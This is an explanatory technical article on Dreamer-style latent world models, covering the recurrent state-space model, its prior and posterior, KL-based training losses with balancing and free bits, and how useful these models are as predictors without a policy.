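# Dreamer-style latent world models: recurrent state-space models and their use as predictors without a policy

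## What a latent world model is and where Dreamer came from

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, given what has happened so far and a sequence of actions. A latent world model makes these predictions in a compact internal code rather than in raw images. Dreamer is a family of software agents built around such a model. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer agent, which learns a model of its environment from recorded experience and then learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, from futures that the model generates. The model and the policy are normally used together, but they are separate networks with separate training objectives, so it is reasonable to ask how useful the model is on its own.

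Several fields use the term "world model" for different things. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts world models by output: renderers produce pixels for human viewers, simulators produce a faithful representation of the world's state, and planners produce actions. In reinforcement learning, a system that outputs actions is called a policy, not a world model. Dreamer's model is closest to the simulators, although its "state" is a learned code that can't be read directly.

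### The reinforcement-learning loop, and what one frame leaves out

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent (a program or a robot, say) learns to act by trial and error. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, a single number that is high when things go well. The rule by which it chooses is its policy: a probability for each action, given the observations and actions up to that point. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards:

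Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number just below one, gives later rewards less weight. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 0.997 for the third Dreamer, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth, as its main test case. The agent moves the right-hand paddle against a computer opponent. It gains a point when the opponent misses and loses one when it misses. The first side to reach 21 wins, so the return of a game lies between −21 and 21. The agent observes the picture on the screen.

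A single frame is not enough to play by, because it shows the ball's position but not its velocity. A ball in the middle of the screen may be moving toward either paddle, climbing or falling, and the right move depends on which. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses this example to explain partial observability. The state of the game, meaning everything about the present that affects the future, is in the console's 128 bytes of memory, but the agent gets only the image, which shows part of that state. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so an agent that knew the full current state would not need to know the past.

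One remedy is frame stacking, which gives the agent the last four frames at once so that it can work out velocity by comparing them. The other is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory in the form of a vector of numbers and updates it with each new frame. Hausknecht and Stone tested a recurrent network on a version of Pong that blacks out each frame with probability one half. The network received one frame at a time and still played well, and some of its individual units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall. On nine ordinary Atari games, it did roughly as well as the frame-stacking network. It estimated how much reward each action would bring and did not predict future frames, but a model that does predict them also needs information from earlier frames to work out where the ball will be next.

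### Why predict in a latent space

A straightforward world model for Pong predicts the next image from the last few. SimPLe, an earlier Atari agent, used the previous four frames. But an image uses far more numbers than it needs to describe the game. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image holds 12,288 numbers, nearly all of them background. Six numbers would capture most of what matters in Pong: the ball's position and velocity (two each) and the heights of the two paddles.

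A latent world model starts with an encoder, a network that compresses each observation into a short code. The model then predicts the next code from the current one and the action. A decoder can turn a code back into an image, which provides a training signal and lets people inspect the predictions, but the model can predict many steps ahead without decoding any images. In DreamerV2, the sampled part of the code consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. What each variable represents is learned in training rather than assigned in advance.

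Small codes reduce the computation needed for prediction. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) could run 2,500 imagined futures in parallel on one graphics processor. Over a full training run, their agent, Dreamer 2, learned from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the 50 million inputs it received from the real game. They report that Dreamer 2 needed 10 accelerator-days for 200 million frames, while SimPLe needed 40 for 4 million. The two systems differ in much besides the space in which they predict, so the latent space alone does not explain the gap. Hafner and colleagues also hypothesize that compact codes may slow the build-up of errors when a model feeds its own predictions back in as inputs.

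Compression discards information, and if training mostly rewards accurate image reconstruction, the model is barely penalized for losing small objects. One pixel is about 0.02% of a 64-by-64 image. A code that left out the ball in Pong would reconstruct almost every pixel correctly but be useless for playing. Something like this may have happened in Video Pinball, the one Atari game that Hafner and colleagues single out as a clear failure of Dreamer 2 against its competitors. The ball in that game occupies a single pixel, and they suspect that the reconstruction loss gave the model too little reason to represent it.

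### Prior, posterior and the distance between them

Suppose the opponent in Pong is about to hit the ball. Before the next frame arrives, the model uses its memory and the agent's last action to forecast the next latent state. The ball may come off the paddle going up or down, so the forecast is a probability distribution, called the prior. When the frame arrives, the model uses it to compute a second distribution, called the posterior. Both distributions depend on all the earlier frames, so "prior" and "posterior" mean only before and after the current one.

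While the agent plays, the posterior keeps the latent state in step with the real game. Without new frames, only the prior is available. One samples a state from the prior, feeds it back in with the next action, and repeats. The result is called an imagined rollout, where "imagined" means only that no observations came in. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by calling a real sequence of events a trajectory and a simulated one a rollout.

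The standard measure of how far the forecast was from the corrected view is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a posterior q and a prior p over possible latent states z it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln( q(z) / p(z) ).

The divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who relied on p when q was the better description. If the prior gave even odds to "up" and "down", and the posterior puts 90% on "up", the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit and equals about 1.44 bits. If the prior had also put 90% on "up", the divergence would have been zero. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions in the first example gives 0.51 nats.

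Training pulls the prior towards the posterior, so that the model's forecasts resemble what it would have inferred after seeing the frame. A small divergence is a good sign only if the code keeps the relevant information. If the code leaves out the ball, the prior and posterior will agree closely because the ball's motion can't make them differ. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues guard against an extreme version of this, a degenerate solution in which the latent dynamics are trivial to predict because they contain no information about the input.

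### Three uses for the same model

**Planning at decision time.** Before each move of the paddle, the agent tries out many action sequences in the model, adds up the predicted rewards for each and carries out the first action of the best one. It plans again when it sees the next frame. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced PlaNet, an agent that works this way without a policy network. PlaNet has to search thousands of candidate sequences at every step.

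**Dreamer trains a policy on imagined rollouts.** Its world model generates practice games in which a policy network, the actor, picks the actions. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each state, including reward beyond the end of the rollout. Once trained, the actor can choose a move directly, without search.

A latent world model can also be tested as a predictor, without an agent that acts on its predictions. The model is given a few frames and a fixed list of actions, and its predictions are compared with what really happened. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) shows this test for a maze and a four-legged robot. The model receives five images and the full list of actions, then predicts the next 45 frames without seeing any of them.

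Different model errors matter in each of the three uses. A planner mainly needs the model to rank short action sequences correctly by reward, and a new frame corrects the model after every move. A policy trained in the model learns to seek states where the model predicts high reward, even if the prediction is wrong. A model used only as a predictor gets no corrections during the rollout, and an error about the ball counts even if it wouldn't affect any decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws a related distinction between model loss, which training minimises, and model error, the gap between model and environment as judged by its effect on planning; neither determines the other.

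### From World Models to Dreamer 4

World Labs trace the phrase "world model" to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people think by trying out events on a miniature model of the world in their heads. By 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber was combining recurrent world models with controllers. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) applied this approach to raw game images using three parts: an autoencoder that compresses each frame, a recurrent network that predicts the next code, and a tiny controller. In one experiment, they trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions. They trained the three parts one after another, and the encoder processed one frame at a time. In Pong, for example, its code could not have contained the ball's velocity, which would have had to be held in the recurrent network's memory. PlaNet, which first appeared as a preprint later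 in 2018, introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which trains compression and prediction together and uses the memory to help interpret each new frame.

Dreamer 1 (2019) kept the RSSM and replaced PlaNet's search with an actor and a critic trained on imagined rollouts, which raised the average score on 20 visual control tasks from 332 to 823. Dreamer 2 (2020) replaced the continuous random variables in the latent state with categorical ones, and was the first agent to reach human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games by learning its behaviour purely inside a separately trained world model. Dreamer 3, a preprint in 2023 and a *Nature* paper in April 2025, added techniques to keep training stable, so that a single configuration worked on more than 150 tasks and found diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World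 Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned from a fixed set of recordings with no access to Minecraft and obtained diamonds in 0.7% of its test episodes. Dreamer 4 makes its predictions with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, instead of an RSSM.

### Does a strong agent imply a good model?

This record can be taken as evidence that the agent's world model is accurate. Hafner and colleagues made this argument explicitly for Dreamer 2, writing that success at learning inside the model "demonstrates that the world model learns to accurately represent the environment". The argument has some merit, because the policy learned only from the model's predictions and would be unlikely to play well if they were worthless.

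However, the early work also showed that a model can be useful without being accurate, so a high score inside it is poor evidence of how a controller will do outside it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a nearly deterministic model of a shooting game where the player must dodge fireballs. The controller survived for an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model, where the monsters had stopped shooting, but only 193 in the real game, slightly less than a policy that acts at random. When the model's predictions were made more random, the best controller scored 918 inside the model and 1,092 in the real game.

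Dreamer's successes are in the real environment, which makes them better evidence, but in the first three generations the agent keeps collecting new experience and the model keeps learning from it. The model may therefore only need to be right about situations that the current policy brings about, and only for the 15 or so steps of a rollout. Lu and colleagues froze the finished models of five agents, including Dreamer 3, and trained a new policy from scratch inside each. All five new policies did much worse in real Pong than the original agents. In one case, the original agent averaged 18.7 points a game and the new policy averaged −21, the lowest possible score. They had only one training run per agent, and a new policy can fail for reasons other than a bad model. Still, results like these make it hard to assume that an agent that does well has a world model that predicts well on its own.

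## The recurrent state-space model, step by step

The recurrent state-space model in PlaNet and the first three versions of Dreamer summarizes the situation in two vectors. A recurrent network produces the first, h, which serves as memory. The second, z, is randomly sampled and represents what h doesn't determine about the present, such as which way the ball bounced off the paddle. The pair {h, z} is the latent state, and the model makes all its predictions from it.

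### One time step

Suppose the agent has just made the move aₜ₋₁ in Pong and the next frame, xₜ, is about to arrive. In the notation that Hafner and colleagues use for Dreamer 3, six functions make up the model:

- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Prior: ẑₜ ∼ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Encoder, or posterior: zₜ ∼ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Reward head: r̂ₜ ∼ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continuation head: ĉₜ ∼ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
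- Decoder: x̂ₜ ∼ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The sign ∼ means "is a random draw from", and a hat marks a prediction.

The sequence model first combines the old memory, the old draw and the last action into a new memory hₜ. In PlaNet and the Dreamers, it is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old memory to keep. The same inputs always produce the same hₜ, so this part of the state is called deterministic. The prior, a small feed-forward network, then turns hₜ into a probability distribution over z.

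When the frame arrives, a convolutional network compresses it into a list of features, and another network combines these with hₜ to give the posterior. The posterior uses only the present and earlier frames. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues note that training could also use later frames to work out the state, but they chose not to because they wanted the model for planning.

The last three functions are the heads, which use the latent state to predict things we can check against the environment. In Pong, the reward head should output +1 when the state describes a ball that has got past the opponent. The continuation head predicts a flag that is 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it ends, so that we can exclude any rewards predicted after the end. Dreamer 2 used a predicted discount factor for this, which falls to zero when the episode ends. The decoder outputs the image.

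The action is an input, and none of the six formulas contains a policy. The computation is the same whether a trained actor, a planner, a human player or a random number generator chose the action.

### Tracking and imagining

The model runs in two modes, which use the same weights and differ only in where z comes from. It takes z from the posterior when tracking, with a frame arriving at every step, and from the prior when imagining, with no frames. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), which uses a Dreamer world model, describes this as one recurrent function that takes either (h, z) or (h, ẑ) as input.

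Typically, the model tracks observed frames first and then switches to imagining, as in Dreamer 3's maze test, where it tracks five frames and imagines 45. At each imagined step, the sequence model takes the drawn z as input rather than a decoded image. Hafner and colleagues contrast this with the VRNN, an earlier model that also combines recurrent and random parts but feeds its generated observations back in, so looking ahead takes a lot of computation.

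Hafner and colleagues compare the RSSM to a non-linear Kalman filter. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking something like an aircraft on a noisy radar, predicts where the aircraft should be now and then corrects the prediction with the new reading. The analogy is good for tracking, but a Kalman filter carries its whole probability distribution forward from step to step, whereas the RSSM carries forward one draw. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes h as acting like the belief about the present before the new observation comes in, which is right as long as that belief is understood to follow from one particular series of draws. Running the same frames through the model twice can therefore produce different values of h, even though f contains no randomness of its own.

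### Why a frame can enter only through z

The frame xₜ appears only in the formula for the posterior. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), who trained a model of this type on a lunar-landing game, explain in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* that the posterior corrects only z, and that h receives observations only through the z that enters it. A surprising frame therefore changes z at once and h one step later.

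The sequence model receives each frame only through z. Giving it the frame directly would add detail to its memory, h, but h would then depend on an input that is missing during imagining. It would also create what Hafner and colleagues call a deterministic shortcut from inputs to reconstructions. The decoder could reconstruct the frame from h alone, so z could stay empty and the prior would have nothing worth predicting. When z is the only route, the prior has to predict whatever information the model takes from a frame, because training penalises the gap between prior and posterior. When a sample from the prior later replaces the posterior's, the sequence model therefore receives the kind of input it was trained on.

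The drawback is that z can hold little information about each frame. Dreamer 2's z can take 32³² different values, or 160 bits per frame, while a 64 by 64 colour image at eight bits per colour value takes 98,304 bits. Any detail missing from the sampled z is also missing from h, unless a later frame supplies it again.

### A ball with two positions

A toy version of Pong illustrates the two modes. Let z have only two values, "left" and "right", for the half of the screen that the ball is in. A new ball has just come into play and the memory holds no information about its position, so the prior is 0.5 for each half. The frame shows a ball a little to the left of the centre line, and the posterior becomes 0.95 left and 0.05 right. By Bayes' rule, such a frame is therefore 19 times as likely with the ball on the left as on the right. The encoder is a network that learned to output the posterior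 probabilities directly, without carrying out that calculation.

Now the frames stop. Suppose that, according to the learned prior, the ball stays in its half for the next step with probability 0.8, whatever the agent does. The chance that the ball is on the left after one imagined step is

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77,

and after two it is

0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2 = 0.662.

After ten steps the probability would be about 0.503, and the frame would be almost useless for predicting the ball's side. If balls really do switch sides one time in five, the prediction should fade this way, and 0.662 is correct.

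The RSSM draws "left" or "right" at each step and uses that draw to compute the next prior, so it never computes 0.77 or 0.662. Those are the frequencies one would see over thousands of rollouts. If the first draw is "left", the next prior is 0.8 to 0.2, and a single rollout may run left, left, right. Each rollout is one possible future, with the ball in a definite place at each step, so how closely it matches what really happened depends on the luck of the draws as well as the quality of the model.

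The example also shows how a new frame can correct a bad draw. One time in 20, the draw from the posterior will be "right" although the ball is on the left. In tracking, the next prior then gives "left" only 0.2, but another frame as clear as the first raises the posterior for "left" to 0.83. In imagining, no frame arrives, so the rollout continues with the ball on the wrong side.

### Why the state needs both parts

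The toy model used a fixed probability of 0.8. But whether a ball will cross the centre line depends on its direction, and z records only "left". In an RSSM the probability depends on h, which can hold the ball's direction from earlier steps. The prior might then be 0.99 for one ball on the left and 0.1 for another.

Removing h and putting everything in z gives a purely stochastic state-space model, in which each state is a random draw based on the last one. Such a model has trouble remembering, because every fact has to pass through a new draw at every step. If a two-valued fact comes through each draw intact with probability 0.95 and otherwise flips, it is correct only 67% of the time after ten steps and 56% after 20, barely better than a coin toss. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the model could in theory learn to set the randomness to zero for the facts it needs to keep, but argue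 that training may not find this solution. One of their tasks requires memory because a cart that has to swing up a pole can move out of a fixed camera's view.

The model could also omit z and keep only h, but then each action sequence would lead to exactly one future. When the ball is equally likely to go up or down, a deterministic network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average, a picture with two half-bright balls. Planning makes matters worse, since a planner tries thousands of action sequences and some will score well only because the model is wrong about them. A deterministic model repeats such a mistake every time, so the search can settle on it. Sampling z makes it harder for a plan to depend on one exact chain of predicted events.

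Hafner and colleagues compared the full RSSM with both alternatives, a purely deterministic GRU and a purely stochastic model. They trained PlaNet with each design five times on each of six simulated control tasks, including the cart and pole, a running cheetah and a walking figure. The agents observed only camera images. Both parts of the state mattered on all six tasks, but the stochastic part mattered more, because the agent did not learn without it.

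That is a strong result for tasks with deterministic physics, and Hafner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The tasks may look random to the agent because the first images don't show the full starting state, or the noise may give the planner a safety margin and lead to more robust action sequences. The second explanation has little to do with prediction, so if it is right, a model that isn't used for planning might need randomness less.

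The comparison has other limitations as a test of predictors. It measures the agent's score, not the accuracy of its forecasts. Removing z also removes the prior, the posterior and the penalty on the gap between them, so the deterministic version differs from the RSSM in more than its lack of noise. The main experiments also used the ReLU activation function. In a separate test, the two simpler designs did better with a smoother function, while the RSSM worked about equally well with either. That choice may explain some of the gap, though it is unlikely to be the only reason an agent failed to learn at all.

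In Oh's summary of the usual reading, h captures long-term structure, and z captures uncertainty and the possibility of several outcomes. This is a fair description of what each part is good at, but the formulas don't enforce it. Each h also depends on earlier draws of z, so the memory in an imagined rollout is built from outcomes the model generated.

### Gaussian and categorical latents

The designers also have to choose what kind of random variable z is. PlaNet uses an h of 200 units and a z of 30 continuous numbers, each drawn from its own Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with a mean and standard deviation that the network supplies. Ha and Schmidhuber had earlier used 32 Gaussian numbers per frame. Dreamer 2 replaced the Gaussians with its 32 categorical variables and enlarged h to 600 units. The model represents each variable as 31 zeros and a single 1, so z is a vector of 1,024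 entries, 32 of which are 1s.

Dreamer 3 keeps the categorical design and scales it up. According to Hafner and colleagues, each variable has between 16 and 96 possible values, depending on the size of the model. The standard version, with 200 million parameters, has 64 values per variable and 8,192 units in h. To limit the number of weights, they split the GRU's recurrent weights into eight blocks, since a fully connected GRU would need four times the weights for twice the memory. Researchers often use smaller models. The Dreamer 3 model in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) has a z of 1,024 entries and an h of 512. Gaussian versions are also still in use. Smolyanskiy and Shock use 16 Gaussian numbers and 256 memory units for a game in which each observation is just eight numbers.

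Training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, and Gaussian and categorical variables need different methods for this. A Gaussian draw can be written as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise that doesn't depend on the network, so z changes smoothly with the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. A categorical draw either jumps to another value or stays the same, so Dreamer 2 uses a straight-through gradient. The model runs forward with the value it drew, but the training step computes its corrections as if the network had passed on the probabilities themselves. These corrections are slightly wrong, but they take little compute and work well in practice.

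Hafner and colleagues write that they do not know why categorical latents work better, but they list four hypotheses. The most interesting one for prediction concerns futures with several distinct possible outcomes. Suppose a Gaussian latent codes "ball going up" as a value near +1 and "ball going down" as a value near −1, and each is equally likely. The best-fitting single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. It peaks at 0, which represents neither outcome, and only about a fifth of its samples fall within 0.2 of +1 or −1. A categorical variable can assign a probability of 0.5 to each outcome. A Gaussian model can work around the problem, for example with a decoder that treats every positive value as "up", but it has to learn to do so.

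The argument applies in full only to one variable at a time, because the prior in Dreamer 3 is factorised, meaning that once h is fixed it draws each variable independently. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be top left or bottom right, and one variable codes the side and another the height. Independent draws will then put the ball in an impossible corner half the time. The model can avoid this by coding the whole position in a single variable, and Hafner and colleagues' training objective pushes the encoder towards codes that a factorised prior can predict. One would have to measure how well this works in a given model.

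Their other hypotheses mostly concern learning. A vector with few ones in it may generalise better. The straight-through gradient leaves out a term that would otherwise scale the corrections, which may keep them from exploding or vanishing. Categories may also suit Atari games because things change abruptly in them, such as when the player enters a new room or an enemy disappears.

In the ablation, Hafner and colleagues put Gaussian latents back into Dreamer 2 and trained it on 55 Atari games. The categorical version did better on 42 games and worse on eight, and the scores differed by less than 5% on the other five. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional games tester, the median score was 1.64 with categorical latents and 1.08 with Gaussian ones. The ablation used two training runs per game and a slightly earlier version of the agent.

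A margin of 42 to eight is hard to attribute to chance, so categories probably do help on Atari. The reason is unclear because the swap changes both the type of distribution and the gradient method. Hafner and colleagues also tried a larger number of two-valued variables and found them worse. Two-valued variables can represent a ball that goes up or down, which suggests that representing splitting futures isn't the only reason categories help. As with PlaNet, the evidence consists of game scores, and the ablation doesn't show that the categorical model's forecasts were more accurate.

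### What the randomness in z stands for

The spread of the prior represents the different things that could happen next, given h. Some of these outcomes are truly random. *NashDreamer* (2026) applies the Dreamer 3 model to games with hidden information, where the only randomness comes from chance events such as dealing cards. The world model treats such an event as a random transition, so the unknown card becomes a draw of z. Other outcomes are already settled but not yet visible, such as the starting position of a robot whose legs are partly out of view. The prior represents both kinds of uncertainty in the same way. It also spreads over events that are predictable in principle but that the network never learned to predict, because they look random during training.

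Dreamer 3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable, which stops the probabilities from reaching zero and keeps the training loss from spiking. In a model with 32 variables, at least one gets its value from the uniform part in about 27% of imagined steps, whatever h contains. Nearly every 15-step rollout will include such a draw. Many of these draws will be harmless, but the model's predictions will be slightly noisy even for a perfectly predictable game.

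z does not represent uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data. Suppose a Pong model's training data contains no game in which the ball hits the very edge of the paddle. When the ball does hit the edge, the prior won't necessarily spread out. It might assign 0.95 to "up" only because its weights produce that value for an input unlike any they were fitted to. Drawing a thousand rollouts doesn't help, because they all come from the same weights and can agree even when the training data gives no basis for the prediction.

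Detecting this kind of uncertainty requires something to compare the model with. A common method is to train an ensemble of several models from different random starting points and see where their predictions disagree. If five models all give 0.5 for "up", the bounce is probably a toss-up. If some give 0.95 and others 0.05, the average can still be 0.5, but the models disagree because the data didn't determine the answer. Murphy traces the use of such ensembles for diverse predictions to PETS, a planning method from 2018. Simulus, the agent in *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025), also handles such uncertainty outside the latent state, using a bonus reward for exploring where the world model is uncertain. A plain RSSM has a single set of weights and no such comparison, so its users need another way to find out where its predictions are unreliable.

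## How the model is trained

One loss function trains all the networks of the RSSM together on recorded experience. Dreamer 3 keeps a replay buffer of past frames, actions and rewards, and each training step uses 16 sequences of 64 consecutive time steps from it. The model goes through each sequence in order and receives the real frame at every step. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the record, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The model doesn't imagine any steps during this training, so the prior has to learn to predict from steps where the frame is also available.

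### A bound on the probability of the frames

A natural aim is to make the recorded frames as probable as possible under the model, given the actions. Take a single frame x first. The model could have produced it from any latent value z, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x | z).

Here p(z) is the prior and p(x | z) comes from the decoder. With Dreamer 2's latents the sum has about 10⁴⁸ terms, far too many to compute, but nearly all of them are negligible because most values of z don't fit the frame. The encoder's posterior q(z) is concentrated on the values that do fit, so it helps to multiply and divide by it:

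p(x) = Σ q(z) · [ p(z) p(x | z) / q(z) ].

The total is the same, but it is now an average over draws from the posterior. The next step is to take logarithms. The logarithm is a curve that bends downwards, so the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). This gives

ln p(x) ≥ Σ q(z) ln p(x | z) − KL(q ‖ p).

The right-hand side is the variational bound. Its first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the frame from the latent state, and its second term subtracts the divergence of the posterior from the prior.

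The toy version of Pong shows how the bound works. The prior gave 0.5 to each half of the screen, and the frame was 19 times as likely with the ball on the left. Suppose the decoder gives this frame a probability of 0.19 if the ball is on the left and 0.01 if it is on the right. The frame's probability is then 0.10, and its logarithm is −2.303. With the posterior (0.95, 0.05), the reconstruction term is −1.808 and the divergence is

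0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.5) ≈ 0.49 nats,

which puts the bound at −2.303 as well. The two agree because 0.95 is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. An encoder that answered 50:50 would have no divergence, but its reconstruction term would be −3.133. An encoder that was certain of "left" would reach −2.354. Raising the bound therefore moves the encoder towards the correct posterior, and the gap between the bound and the true value is the divergence of q from that posterior.

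In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues apply the same two steps to a whole sequence. The probabilities of successive latent states multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the bound becomes a sum over time steps:

ln p(frames | actions) ≥ Σₜ E[ ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ) ].

E is the average over draws from the posterior, which training estimates with a single draw per step. Rewards add terms of the same kind as those for the frames. If the decoder outputs the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, as in PlaNet, the reconstruction term is minus half the squared error summed over all pixels, plus a constant.

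For sequences, the bound usually stays below the true value even when the encoder is well trained. This is because the RSSM's posterior uses only present and past frames, while a later frame can reveal where the ball must have been earlier.

### How the divergence trains the prior

The reconstruction term doesn't require forecasting, because the decoder works from a z drawn from the posterior, which the encoder computes using the frame being reconstructed. The prior appears only in the divergence term, so a model trained on reconstruction alone could track a game perfectly and still produce meaningless rollouts.

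Suppose the memory h shows that the ball is well inside the left half and moving further left, but the prior still gives 0.5 to each side. Each new frame produces the posterior (0.95, 0.05), so the divergence is 0.49 nats. Raising the prior for "left" to 0.8 cuts it to 0.09, and raising it to 0.95 removes it. If the ball is equally likely to appear on either side, the average divergence is lowest with the prior at 0.5, so training leaves the prior there. The remaining 0.49 nats are the information the frame brought, and no better model could remove them.

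Training can also reduce the divergence by moving the posterior towards the prior. In moderation this is useful because, according to Hafner and colleagues in the Dreamer 2 paper, it limits how much information the posterior takes from each image and encourages the model to reuse what it already holds in memory. But the prior is poor early in training, and pulling the posterior towards it then can remove information that the model needs.

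A rough calculation shows how the code could come to omit a small ball. Suppose the ball is one white pixel on a black 64 by 64 colour image, with colour values between 0 and 1. Omitting the ball worsens the reconstruction by about 1.5 nats per frame (half the squared error, over three colour channels). Including its position when the prior can't yet predict it raises the divergence by ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats per frame, so at first the bound is higher without the ball. Once the prior can follow the ball's motion, the 8.3 nats arise only when a new ball appears, and including the ball gives a higher total bound after six frames. However, the prior can't learn the ball's motion while the code omits the ball.

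Dreamer 2 addresses this problem with KL balancing. The loss includes the divergence twice, once to train the prior with the posterior held fixed and once to train the posterior with the prior held fixed. The first term has weight 0.8 and the second 0.2, so the prior moves towards the posterior faster than the posterior moves towards the prior. Hafner and colleagues compared this with the ordinary divergence on 55 Atari games. Balancing did better on 44 games and worse on six, and raised the median score from 0.84 to 1.64 on a scale where a professional games tester scores 1.

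### The loss of Dreamer 3

Dreamer 3 minimises the sum of the following quantity over all time steps:

L = 1 · L_pred + 1 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep.

The prediction loss covers everything that the heads output:

L_pred = − ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ).

The dynamics loss and the representation loss are the two copies of the divergence:

L_dyn = max( 1, KL( sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ) )

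L_rep = max( 1, KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ) ).

The stop-gradient sg(·) leaves a value unchanged but makes the training step treat it as a constant. The dynamics loss treats the posterior as a fixed target and updates only the prior and the memory that feeds it. The representation loss holds the prior fixed and moves the posterior towards it. The two losses always have the same numerical value and differ only in which networks they change.

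Only the dynamics loss trains the prior to predict. Without the representation loss, the encoder could learn codes that are good for reconstruction but impossible to predict. With equal weights and no stop-gradients, training would pull the encoder's output at full strength toward the prior's poor early predictions.

The small weight on the representation loss also has to suit very different images. Hafner and colleagues explain that detailed three-dimensional scenes contain many details irrelevant to the task, so a larger weight, which favours predictable codes, helps. In simple games a single pixel can matter, so the weight has to be small. Dreamer 2 scaled the whole divergence by 0.1 on Atari and by 1 on continuous control, which made the effective weight on the encoder 0.02 and 0.2 respectively. Dreamer 3 uses 0.1 everywhere. In the example of the one-pixel ball, the 8.3 nats then count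 as 0.83, less than the 1.5 nats by which encoding the ball reduces the reconstruction loss, so training pushes the encoder to include the ball from the start.

Both divergences compare a prior and a posterior for the same stream of frames, so Dreamer 3's loss doesn't train the model to give the same code to two differently coloured pictures of the same situation. *VIGOR* (2026), a method for agents whose surroundings change in appearance, adds a loss for this reason.

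### Free bits and the empty code

If the encoder and the prior output the same distribution for every frame, the divergence is zero, but z carries no information about the frame. Only the prediction loss discourages this, and its effect can be weak early in training, when the decoder has not yet learned to use z. The divergence, however, falls as soon as the encoder discards information.

The floor of 1 nat in both losses, a technique known as free bits, reduces this pressure. When the divergence is below 1, both losses are constant and have zero gradient, so only the prediction loss changes the weights at that step. The model can therefore take in up to 1 nat of unpredictable information per frame without a penalty, which is enough to record the outcome of one coin toss (0.69 nats) but not two.

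In the toy version of Pong, the divergence of 0.49 nats is below the floor, so this latent alone would produce no gradient for the prior or the posterior. A single two-valued latent with an even prior could never exceed the floor, because its divergence is at most 0.69 nats. But Dreamer 3 has 32 latents, and *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) states that the floor applies to the sum of their divergences. Three latents with 0.49 nats each total about 1.5 nats, which exceeds the floor, so all three receive the full gradient. Divided evenly among the 32 latents, the floor is about 0.03 nats each.

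The loss sums over the latent variables, so its strength depends on how many there are. *DreamFormer* (2026), which describes a robot-manipulation system with a transformer world model, uses 64 categorical variables instead of 32 and reports that this larger latent was more prone to collapse. The paper attributes part of the problem to the sum, which penalises the posterior about twice as strongly if the weights are unchanged. Training gave the dynamics loss about ten times the weight of the representation loss early on and later settled on four to one, the same ratio as Dreamer 2.

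PlaNet used a single, unbalanced KL divergence with a floor of 3 nats. Hafner and colleagues removed Dreamer 3's robustness techniques one at a time on 14 varied tasks and found that the combination of KL balancing and free bits mattered most. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others.

The floor also applies to the dynamics loss, so training doesn't correct a prior that is slightly wrong at a step where little else is surprising. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to use the model as a predictor. In the earlier example, the memory showed the ball moving further left while the prior stayed at 0.5. If all the other latents were predictable, that step would not improve the prior. Other steps may still improve it, since the weights are shared, but reducing the divergence from 1 nat to zero does not lower the loss. The logged loss also doesn't show how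 far below 1 nat the divergence is, so measuring this requires computing the divergence without the floor.

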